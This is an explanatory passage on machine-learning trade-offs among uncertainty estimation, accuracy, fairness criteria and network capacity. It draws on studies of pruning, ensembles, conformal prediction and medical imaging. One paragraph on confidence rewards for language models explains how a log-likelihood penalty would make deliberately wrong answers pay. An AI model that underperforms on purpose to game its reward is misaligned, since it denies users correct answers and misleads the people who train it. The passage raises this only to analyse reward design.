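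Another option is to start from a network with richer features. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds an uncertainty head to a vision transformer (a type of image network) already trained on other data. The method constrains only the head, on the assumption that this training has prevented collapse.

The Laplace method estimates uncertainty from a trained network without retraining it. In experiments by Wizgall and colleagues, its estimates improved when the network had been trained with spectral normalization. Engineers who plan to add a post-hoc estimator may therefore have to choose training methods with it in mind, and those choices can affect accuracy.

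Separate training can also leave less data for the prediction network. DEUP, one of the methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested, trains one network to make predictions and another to estimate the size of its errors. The second network needs errors on examples that the first was not trained on, so they held back 20% of the training data. DEUP's epistemic estimates were among the two worst of the 17 methods, even though its second network takes the original inputs rather than the first network's features. Separate weights therefore don't ensure good estimates. One reason may be that the second network had few examples to learn from.

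### What the URL benchmark found

Kirchhof and colleagues designed the URL (Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning) benchmark to measure how well a network's features and uncertainty estimates carry over to new data. They used each of eleven methods to train two types of network on ImageNet, then tested the networks on images of birds, cars and products from classes they had not learned.

The first measure is how often an image's nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to the same class. The second is an AUROC that measures how often images with a wrong neighbour get higher uncertainty than images with a correct one. No method did well on the second measure, where the best average was 0.569, compared with 0.68 for a network trained directly on the new classes.

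To look for a trade-off, Kirchhof and colleagues tried about ten settings for each of the 22 combinations of method and network, then compared the setting with the best features to the one with the best uncertainty score. In 14 of the 22 combinations, choosing one meant a large loss on the other. In the most extreme example they give, raising the uncertainty score by 0.01 reduced the share of correct neighbours by 21 percentage points.

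This comparison probably overstates the conflict. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the best setting for one would usually differ from the best setting for the other. Correlations across all the settings are more informative. They were negative in 15 of the 22 cases, which is only moderate evidence of a general trade-off. If the cases were independent and positive and negative correlations equally likely, 15 or more would be negative about 7% of the time.

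Some methods did well on both measures. In loss prediction, one of these methods, a small head reads the features and predicts the classifier's loss for each image. Its uncertainty score was 0.568, and 53% of neighbours were correct, against 57% for the method with the best features. The head's errors also train the shared layers, so the result shows that joint training can work but not what a head on frozen features could achieve. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether there is a general trade-off.

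Ni and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing an ensemble with and without their method, DAPPr, which replaces the usual classification loss with one that also trains the network to estimate how much evidence there is for each class. On CIFAR10, DAPPr reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 93.6% but raised the score for detecting photographs of house numbers from 86.9 to 94.7 out of 100. On CIFAR100, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.4% and the same detection score fell from 75.1 to 74.3, although detection improved slightly on another set of images. The value of joint training can therefore depend heavily on the task.

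### Confidence in language models

The same choice arises for language models. One option is a probe, a small classifier that reads a finished model's hidden values and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. A probe leaves the answers unchanged, but it can use only the information in those values. The other option is to train the model itself to state a confidence with each answer.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Engineers can add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

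reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². For an answer that is right 80% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.8 gives an expected reward of 0.64, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.60. Accuracy and calibration don't conflict under this reward, because p² rises with p and the model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

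These goals could conflict if the penalty were the negative log-likelihood. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0, so the model would do better by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose. As with variance outputs, the choice of loss can create a conflict that isn't inherent in the goals.

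Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training with the Brier reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The Brier reward also gave better confidence estimates than separate classifiers trained to judge the answers afterwards. So in this case, protecting accuracy did not require separating uncertainty estimation from answering.

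Separation still has a practical advantage because engineers can add or replace an estimator without retesting the model's answers. Joint training doesn't guarantee that the answers will stay the same, as the results on CIFAR100 show. But if the finished model's features don't contain the signs of a likely mistake, engineers have to change either the features or the estimator's inputs.

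## What fairness demands of a network

A fairness requirement restricts a network's answers so that some statistic is equal across groups, whereas an uncertainty estimator gives the network something extra to compute. Some fairness requirements conflict with one another whatever the network's size, while others may be harder to meet when the network is small.

### Four definitions and what they leave out

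Suppose a car predicts whether each pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. Let Y = 1 if the person steps out and Ŷ = 1 if the car predicts it, and let A be the person's group, child or adult. Statistical parity requires the car to raise this alarm for the same share of each group (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = child) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = adult)

The formula does not contain Y, so it does not measure whether the alarms are correct. If 50% of children and 20% of adults step out, even a perfect predictor violates it. With equal numbers of children and adults, a car that satisfies it must get at least 15% of its predictions wrong, for example by raising the alarm for 35% of each group. Chouldechova (2017) in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* considers statistical parity suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

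Equal opportunity applies the same condition only to people who do step out:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = child) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = adult)

The car then misses the same share of each group, but it could still brake needlessly for far more children than adults. Equalized odds closes this gap by also requiring equal false alarm rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = child) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = adult), for y = 0 and y = 1

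Under this criterion, an alarm can still be more likely to be correct for one group than for the other. A car whose predictions are equally bad for both groups also satisfies the criterion.

Calibration within groups concerns the score S, the car's stated probability that a person will step out. For every score s and every group a, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

Like a low ECE, this does not guarantee that the scores are informative, since a car could satisfy it by giving every child 0.5 and every adult 0.2. The review *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) cites work showing that someone can manipulate a risk score by ignoring information about the favoured group, while keeping the score calibrated. The review compares this to redlining, a historical form of discrimination in lending.

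Engineers rarely demand exact equality. The usual approach is to minimise the ordinary loss while keeping the gap between groups below a chosen limit, according to Panero, Wit and Scutari in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026). They warn that the measured gap is uncertain. For example, a miss rate of 0.2 measured on 25 children has a standard error of 0.08, so a difference of 0.1 between two such groups could easily be due to chance.

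### A conflict that capacity cannot remove

Chouldechova derives an identity that links four properties of any yes-or-no predictor:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that steps out. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people stepping out whom the car misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people staying on the kerb for whom it raises a false alarm. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, the numbers for 1,000 children and 1,000 adults are as follows:

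| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who step out | 500 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who stay on the kerb | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The calculation holds however the car makes its predictions. Engineers can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To bring the children's rate down to 0.05 at the same PPV, the car would have to miss 80% of the children who step out. If the adults' rate instead rose to 0.20 at the same FNR, only half of the car's alarms for adults would be correct.

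Chouldechova applied the identity to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the share with a high-risk rating was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be true, because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. However, if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in recorded rates reflects policing rather than conduct.

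*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. The conditions are calibration within groups and two others. In the car example, these two require that people who step out have the same average score in both groups, and that people who stay on the kerb do too. The proof assumes that the predictor has the true probability for every combination of features. A larger network could at best learn these probabilities, so the result would still apply to it.

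A short proof comes from Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Let c_fp be the average score of people who stay on the kerb, and c_fn the average amount by which the scores of people who step out fall short of 1. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − p) × c_fp + p × (1 − c_fn) = p, so c_fn = (1 − p)/p × c_fp

For the children this gives c_fn = c_fp, and for the adults c_fn = 4 × c_fp. The two groups can have the same c_fn and the same c_fp only if both are zero, which means perfect prediction.

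The conflict therefore disappears when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting the three conditions even approximately requires data close to one of these cases. Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception, because it covers only the alarms. If the car never raises a false alarm, the PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero, even if it misses 20% of each group. But calibration also applies to people for whom the car raises no alarm. In the example, 100 of 600 such children would step out, but only 40 of 840 such adults, so giving them all the same score would break calibration.

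Pleiss and colleagues found that calibration is compatible with equalising one error rate across groups, but only in an unattractive way. Suppose c_fn is 0.4 for children and 0.3 for adults, and engineers cannot improve the children's scores. They can raise the adults' c_fn to 0.4 by replacing the scores of a random 20% of adults with the adult base rate of 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4. This makes the predictions for adults worse without helping any child, and Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative does better.

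### Which groups lose accuracy when a network shrinks

Pruning reduces a network's capacity by setting some of its weights, usually the smallest, to zero. Comparing the pruned network with the original shows how the lost capacity affects different groups. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) made this comparison for networks that detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but it raised the false positive rate by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women, relative to each group's original rate.

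Hooker and colleagues connect this with how rare each group is. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. They conclude that compression sacrifices performance on rare features to preserve overall accuracy. But relative increases can look large when the starting rate is low, so the table converts the reported changes back into error rates.

| Group | False positives, original | False positives, pruned | Missed blonds, original | Missed blonds, pruned |
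|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Younger people | 2.59% | 2.68% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Older people | 3.18% | 4.33% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

In percentage points, the gap between men and women narrowed slightly on both measures, while the gap between younger and older people widened on both. The largest disparity, the high share of blond men whom the network misses, existed before pruning. *Balancing Act* (2023) deliberately measures only the change in each group's accuracy after pruning, so an unfair network has a disparity of zero if every group's accuracy falls by the same amount.

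In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) report a clearer case. They pruned a ResNet-18 that classifies faces by ethnicity in the UTKFace dataset. Accuracy on white people, who make up 42% of the images, held steady or rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy on the smallest group, which is labelled "Others" and makes up 7% of the images, started much lower and dropped sharply.

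Their explanation begins with the gradients at the end of training, when the pulls of the different groups on the weights cancel out. With two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the data,

0.9 × g_large + 0.1 × g_small = 0

so the small group's gradient is nine times as large and points the opposite way. To a first approximation, any small change to the weights then affects the small group's average loss nine times as much. This explains the greater sensitivity of small groups, but not why pruning should hurt them, since a change in the other direction would help. Tran and colleagues also point to groups whose examples lie close to the decision boundary, where small changes to the weights can easily flip the answer.

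Later experiments suggest that moderate pruning need not harm any group. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise 40 attributes in CelebA at once. Average accuracy was 90.4% without pruning, 91.3% with 95% of the weights removed and 91.1% with 99.5% removed. They also measured bias amplification, how far a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. If women are 60% of the people with wavy hair but 65% of the people the network labels as having it, the amplification is 0.05.

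Iofinova and colleagues removed 90–95% of the weights without significantly increasing bias. They attribute their higher accuracy, compared with Hooker and colleagues' work, to longer training and to ranking weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer. Whether a given share of the weights is enough can therefore depend on the training.

When more than 95% of the weights were removed, bias did rise for some attributes. The networks also became less certain, and their predictions for different attributes became more closely related, which Iofinova and colleagues interpret as a sign of less expressive features. This looks like a real capacity shortage, but the pruning is extreme, since a ResNet-18 with 99.5% of its weights removed has only about 56,000 left.

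Sharing one network among many tasks also reduced bias. For the attribute "oval face", bias amplification with respect to gender was 0.15 in an unpruned network trained on that attribute alone and 0.04 in a network trained on all 40 attributes. If the tasks had mainly competed for capacity, the shared network should have done worse.

### Larger networks and misleading cues

A larger network can also be less accurate on a rare group. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied tasks with a spurious cue, which usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. In CelebA, the cue for blond hair is gender. In Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs, the cue is the background, since most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

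Researchers gave rare groups extra weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally, and measured the error on the worst-performing group. Larger networks had lower average error but higher worst-group error.

| Dataset | Best small network, worst-group error | Networks that fit every training example, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

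The large networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly, so they had the capacity to fit this group. Sagawa and colleagues argue that the networks relied on the cue and memorised the exceptions, because training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training images follow the cue, while the genuine features give the wrong answer for 20% of all images. A network that uses the cue has to memorise 100 images, and one that uses the genuine features has to memorise 200. If only 700 images followed the cue, a network that used it would have to memorise 300, so using the genuine features would require less memorisation.

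In simulations, making the network larger increased worst-group error only when both most examples followed the cue and the cue was less noisy than the genuine features. With equal groups, the larger networks did better on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that large size can push a linear model's worst-group error to at least two thirds, but the proof applies only when at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the cue.

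Giving rare groups extra weight stops working once a model can fit every training example. In the linear model, long training without a penalty on large parameters leads to the same solution whatever weights the groups get. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size works much better. On CelebA this left only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with extra weight on rare groups, did worse on both measures, with an average error of 11.3%.

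Size seems less harmful under ordinary training, which minimises the average loss without reweighting examples. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger networks did not increase worst-group error on any of their image or text tasks. Pretrained networks improved with size on two of the datasets. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a ResNet-18. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

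These results don't contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who found that ordinary training led to poor performance on the worst group at every network size. When training gives rare groups extra weight, a small network has to use genuine features because it cannot memorise the exceptions, an advantage that a large network lacks.

More recent work suggests why networks adopt such cues. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a cue and its test loss on data like the training set, where the cue can improve predictions. Giving up the cue can therefore reduce average accuracy, and a larger network cannot prevent this if the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2025) that improving average accuracy can also widen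 gaps between groups on some tasks.

### Fairness conflicts under the growth test

A conflict passes the growth test if it fades as the network grows. The conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates fails this test when base rates differ, although engineers could mistake a smaller gap in error rates for a pass. If a larger network raised the PPV in the example from 0.8 to 0.95 with the same FNR, the false positive rate would fall from 0.20 to 0.042 for children and from 0.05 to 0.011 for adults. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 3, but the children's rate would still be four times the adults'. Noise in the data also limits how much predictions can improve. Statistical parity also conflicts with accuracy at any network size when base rates differ, because even a perfect predictor has to introduce errors to satisfy it.

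When engineers give rare groups extra weight in training, spurious cues do more harm as the network gets larger. The harm disappears when the data are balanced, which suggests that the data and the training method cause it.

In experiments by Iofinova and colleagues, pruning increased bias only when very few weights were left, which suggests that a network with more capacity can avoid these losses. However, pruning is an imperfect substitute for training networks of different sizes, because the pruned network starts from weights or a structure that suited a larger one.

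A question closer to the claim by Sicking and colleagues is whether a fairness constraint lowers accuracy more in a small network than in a large one. Tran and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They pruned a small image network, then retrained it with a constraint that pushed each age group's loss towards the overall loss. The gap in the table is the highest age-group accuracy minus the lowest, in percentage points.

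| Weights removed | Accuracy, ordinary pruning | Accuracy, with constraint | Gap, ordinary pruning | Gap, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 | 5.0 |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in the largest version and 8.7 in the smallest, as we would expect if smaller versions were short of capacity. But it also reduced the gap far more in the smallest version, so the two losses do not correspond to the same gain in fairness. At 70% it lowered accuracy and slightly widened the gap. Ordinary pruning did not widen the gap here either, and the most heavily pruned network was the most accurate, so this network may not have been short of capacity. A better comparison would be to train networks of several sizes to the same gap and measure how much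 accuracy each loses.

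## What happens when fairness and uncertainty methods are combined

Making a network fairer can also change its uncertainty estimates, and adding an uncertainty estimator can change how well the network serves different groups. Sicking and colleagues expected such trade-offs or synergies, and experiments have found both. The conflicts found so far seem to come mostly from the training data and from differences between groups, and at least one grew when researchers added parameters.

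### Abstaining when uncertain

A network can abstain, or decline to answer, when its uncertainty estimate is above a threshold. A clinic might then send the case to a doctor, and a self-driving car might slow down. Abstention improves accuracy on the cases the network answers only if it would have been wrong more often on the cases it declines. This can be true for some groups but not others.

Suppose a network classifies 100 adults and 100 children, and gets 90 of the adults and 80 of the children right. It abstains on ten adults, six of whom it would have got wrong, so its accuracy on the other 90 is 95.6%. It also abstains on 20 children. The gap between the groups, which was 10 percentage points at first, then depends on how many of the 20 wrong answers about children it avoids:

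| Wrong answers avoided | Accuracy on the other 80 children | Gap to adults |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.8% | 1.8 points |
| 4 (no better than chance) | 80.0% | 15.6 points |
| 0 | 75.0% | 20.6 points |

Something close to the case in the last row could happen when a network relies on a misleading cue. For example, a network that uses gender to recognise blond hair may misclassify many blond men with high confidence. It may have low confidence only for the men whose hair is so clearly blond that it overrides the cue, so abstaining on those men would remove mostly correct answers.

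Even in the first row, the network abstains on twice as many children as adults. This may harm the children if they wait a long time for a doctor to review their cases, but a careful review may be better for them than the network's answer.

### Fairness training in three medical tasks

*Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) tested whether training for fairness affects this kind of abstention. It compared three ways of training the same network. The baseline ignored the groups. Balanced training discarded images until both groups were the same size. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) kept all the images but gave more weight to the group with the higher loss.

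They estimated uncertainty by combining an ensemble with dropout. They trained three networks from different starting weights and ran each one 20 times with dropout on, which gave 60 predictions per image. They then lowered the uncertainty threshold step by step and measured the gap between the groups on the remaining predictions. If the uncertainty estimates are good, removing the most uncertain predictions should narrow the gap and raise accuracy.

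The first task was to classify photographs of skin lesions into eight types, with patients split at the age of 60.

| Training | Accuracy, 60 and over | Accuracy, under 60 | Initial gap | Gap as uncertain predictions drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.7% | 76.8% | 1.9 points | Narrows |
| Balanced | 77.3% | 76.7% | 0.6 points | Widens |
| GroupDRO | 79.6% | 78.4% | 1.2 points | Widens slightly |

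Balanced training reduced the initial gap between older and younger patients by about two thirds, but only by making the network less accurate for both groups. It also reversed the effect of abstention, so a clinic that set aside the uncertain cases would have widened the gap.

The results for individual lesion types vary much more. For melanoma, balanced training cut the gap from 10.5 points to 0.7 by raising accuracy for younger patients from 64.6% to 74.4%, with no loss for older ones. For squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, the gap fell from 29.2 points to 4.2 because the network became much worse at recognising it in both groups. Before balancing, it identified 20 of 24 cases in older patients and 13 of 24 in younger ones, but afterwards it identified only four and five, respectively.

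This probably happened because balancing also removed a lot of data. Mehta and colleagues write that it cut the training set from 19,152 images to 14,502, but their appendix gives 18,850 and 8,332. The appendix is more plausible because they balanced the age groups within each lesion type, so the size of the smaller group limited how many images of that type they could keep, and those limits add up to 8,332. The figure of 14,502 matches a separate experiment in which they split the patients by sex. For squamous cell carcinoma, the number of training images fell from 522 to 104.

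The second task was to outline brain tumours in scans, with patients grouped by tumour size. Balancing cut the training set from 198 scans to 60. The Dice score, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, fell from 90.3 to 82.3 for large tumours and from 87.0 to 83.5 for small ones. Balancing narrowed the gap between the groups before any uncertain parts of the scans were excluded, but the gap widened again as those parts were removed.

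These comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data, which by itself makes uncertainty harder to estimate. A fair control would be a network trained on an equally small random sample with the original mix of groups. The paper doesn't include one, but another of its experiments comes fairly close. When Mehta and colleagues grouped the tumour scans by hospital instead of size, balancing left 148 of the 198 scans, and the Dice scores for whole tumours fell by less than one point. This suggests that most of the accuracy lost in the main tumour experiment came from training on fewer scans.

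The case is less clear for the uncertainty estimates. When Mehta and colleagues split the skin patients by sex, balancing removed only 11% of the training images, and they describe the results as similar to those for age. That would be evidence that lost data is not the whole explanation. But the baseline was equally accurate for men and women, at 83.0%, so balancing had no gap in overall accuracy to narrow.

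GroupDRO avoids the problem because it uses every image. Its results were mixed for skin lesions and brain tumours but good for predicting patients' scores on two Alzheimer's tests from brain scans. On one test, ADAS-13, the error (RMSE) fell from 9.68 to 9.12 for patients under 70 and from 8.18 to 8.10 for older ones. The gap between the age groups was smaller than the baseline's, and it narrowed further as uncertain predictions were removed.

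Mehta and colleagues conclude from the skin results that a single model cannot both reduce the gap and estimate uncertainty well. Their Alzheimer's result is a counterexample, although it comes from a small dataset with 65 test patients in each group. Because GroupDRO and the baseline used the same architecture, the result also shows that a network of that size could achieve both goals. They did not vary network size, so their experiments cannot show whether too little capacity contributed to the conflicts in the other two tasks.

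### Ensembles that help one group more

In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, fairness training changed the uncertainty estimates. Schweighofer and colleagues instead asked whether deep ensembles, which engineers often choose for their uncertainty estimates, change fairness. They trained 1,000 networks and compared ensembles of ten with their individual members on 15 tasks. Twelve tasks used photographs of faces from the FairFace and UTKFace datasets, and three used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset.

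The ensemble was more accurate than its average member on every task, but some gaps between groups grew and others shrank. The table's parity gap and opportunity gap are the differences that statistical parity and equal opportunity require to be zero, with one of the two classes treated as positive. A plus sign means the ensemble's gap was larger than its average member's.

| Prediction and groups | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
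|---|---|---|---|
| Age, men and women (FairFace) | +0.022 | +0.022 | +0.017 |
| Age, white and non-white people (FairFace) | +0.022 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| Gender, younger and older people (FairFace) | +0.014 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Race, younger and older people (FairFace) | +0.015 | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Race, younger and older people (UTKFace) | +0.021 | +0.013 | +0.007 |
| No finding on X-ray, younger and older people (CheXpert) | +0.005 (AUROC) | +0.001 | +0.008 |

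The largest changes in the fairness gaps were increases. When the networks predicted whether a person was under 40, the ensemble raised accuracy from 0.794 to 0.816 and the parity gap between men and women from 0.173 to 0.194. Some gaps shrank, such as the opportunity gap between younger and older people when the networks predicted gender. The direction of the change can also depend on the data. In the results for race, combining the same networks into an ensemble reduced the parity gap on FairFace, which they were trained on, but increased it on UTKFace.

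In the example with the largest increase, accuracy did not fall for either group. The ensemble correctly identified a larger share of the men in the positive class, while the share for women stayed about the same. It also made fewer false positives for both groups, especially women. Schweighofer and colleagues found that accuracy rose for both groups on all 15 tasks.

This helps explain why earlier work reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, *Fair-Ensemble* (Ko and colleagues, 2023) found that deep ensembles had only positive effects. Ko and colleagues measured changes in each group's accuracy rather than using the standard measures of group fairness. In most of their experiments, the groups were also sets of classes that were easy or hard for a network, not groups of people. If accuracy rises from 70% to 72% in one group and from 80% to 84% in another,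 both groups benefit but the gap grows from 10 to 12 points. So the two teams disagree more about whether a wider gap matters when every group gains than about what ensembles do.

### Why the gains are unequal

Averaging helps only when the members of an ensemble disagree, so a group on which they disagree more has more to gain. Schweighofer and colleagues measure this with the average predictive diversity. For each example, it is

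diversity = log(average probability of the correct class) − average of log(probability of the correct class)

Suppose two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their average is 0.5, so the diversity is −0.69 − (−1.20) = 0.51. If both members assign 0.5, the diversity is zero and the ensemble does no better than either of them. On the real datasets, diversity differed greatly between groups in the tasks where ensembling changed fairness, and only slightly in the others.

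Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether diversity was the cause by creating two artificial groups from photographs of T-shirts and shirts. Each input in the first group contained the same photograph twice. Each input in the second contained two different photographs of the same type of garment, so different members could learn to rely on different parts of the input. The ensemble improved on its members only for the second group. Overall accuracy rose from 0.894 to 0.924, and the opportunity gap rose from 0.080 to 0.133.

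In a second version, they replaced the extra photograph with random noise and then gradually restored the photograph for one group. With only noise, the ensemble raised accuracy by 0.005 and hardly changed the opportunity gap. With the full photograph, it raised accuracy by 0.030 and the gap by 0.055. This is good evidence that differences in diversity can cause unequal gains, but it doesn't show why members disagree more about some groups of real people.

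The result is hard to reconcile with the argument that a shortage of capacity causes the conflict. Some gaps grew even though an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network. Adding members differs from enlarging a network, because each member keeps its original capacity. But Schweighofer and colleagues also varied the size of the members, using ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. In the tasks where ensembling affected fairness, the effect grew with member size. If the capacity argument were right, larger members should have reduced the conflict.

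### Separate thresholds for each group

A binary classifier normally chooses the positive class when it gives that class a probability above 0.5. Engineers can narrow a gap between groups without retraining by using held-out data to choose a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method in 2016, and it worked well with the ensembles.

For age prediction on FairFace, Schweighofer and colleagues chose the thresholds so that the ensemble's parity gap between men and women would match that of a single network. The gap fell from 0.194 to 0.176, and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.816 to 0.818. For the same prediction with groups defined by race, they aimed for a gap of 0.05:

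| | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, usual threshold | 0.794 | 0.107 |
| Single network, separate thresholds | 0.795 | 0.061 |
| Ensemble, usual threshold | 0.816 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble, separate thresholds | 0.818 | 0.063 |

Separate thresholds also reduced the single network's gap at no cost in accuracy, but the ensemble kept its advantage of about two percentage points.

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the success partly to calibration. Their ensembles had a lower ECE than single networks on every task. A single network's accuracy was about the same for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, and its best threshold varied a lot from run to run, whereas the ensembles had a clear best threshold for each group. Better uncertainty estimates therefore made the unfairness easier to correct, a synergy that Sicking and colleagues thought possible.

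The correction carries over poorly to different data. Schweighofer and colleagues chose thresholds for gender prediction that reduced the parity gap between younger and older people to 0.05 on FairFace. The same thresholds reduced the gap on UTKFace only from 0.181 to 0.117. The correction also requires each person's group as an input at the time of the decision. A car would have to estimate whether a pedestrian is a child before choosing the threshold, and it would probably make the most mistakes in the cases that are already difficult.

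Another attempted fix gave more weight to the ensemble's fairer members. This did not clearly improve the combination of accuracy and fairness, and the results varied widely.

### Prediction sets

A network can give a set of possible answers instead of abstaining, such as "child or adult", and make the set larger when it is less certain. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose the size. It needs labelled examples that the network was not trained on. For each example, engineers compute a score, often 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct class. If they have 99 examples and want the set to include the correct answer 90% of the time, they take the 90th smallest score as the limit.

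If this limit is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if the network gives "adult" 0.60, "child" 0.30, "cyclist" 0.07 and "signpost" 0.03, the set is "adult or child". The 90% guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated, as long as the new images come from the same source as the labelled examples.

However, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If 90% of pedestrians are adults and the rest are children, sets that contain the correct answer for 92% of adults but only 72% of children still reach 90% overall (0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 72 = 90).

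Engineers can fix this by computing a separate limit for each group, but each group then needs enough labelled examples. With fewer than nine examples of children, no limit based on their scores can guarantee 90% coverage, so the sets for children must contain every class. And if the network is worse at recognising children, it can reach 90% for them only by giving them larger sets. A person acting on these sets learns less from "adult, child or cyclist" than from "adult", so equal coverage might even increase the difference between groups in how often the person's final decision is right.

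More capacity might help here, because a network that recognises children better would need smaller prediction sets for them. But average and group coverage differ because of what the method guarantees, and a larger network would not change that. Mehta and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods that researchers still need to test for this purpose.

### Unfairness that accuracy does not reveal

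Uncertainty estimates may also help engineers find unfairness. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose dividing the average uncertainty of a network's predictions for one group by the average for another. They treat a ratio more than 0.2 away from 1 as unfair.

They use Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a range of likely values instead of a single value. The network makes ten predictions for each input, each with newly sampled weights. The epistemic part of the uncertainty comes from how much these predictions differ. For two classes, the aleatoric part is the average of 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This average ranges from 0, when every prediction is completely certain, to 0.5, when every prediction rates both classes equally likely.

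Three artificial datasets show that equal predictions and equal uncertainty are independent of each other:

| Dataset | Accuracy in the two groups | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 4.68 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.87 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.74 and 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

On the first two datasets, the network looks fair by the usual measures, including statistical parity and equal opportunity, but it is much less certain about one group. On the third, it is much less accurate for one group but equally uncertain about both. An engineer who checked only accuracy or only uncertainty would miss one of these problems.

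However, this measure can be high even when the data contains little noise. On the first dataset, the aleatoric uncertainty for the worse-off group is 0.49, almost the maximum. This implies an average confidence of at most 0.56, although the network is right 95% of the time. The group's two classes lie close together but don't overlap, so there is little noise to explain the uncertainty. The network is underconfident about this group, which cleaner data would not fix. This is still unfair, because a system that abstained when uncertain would withhold many correct answers for this group.

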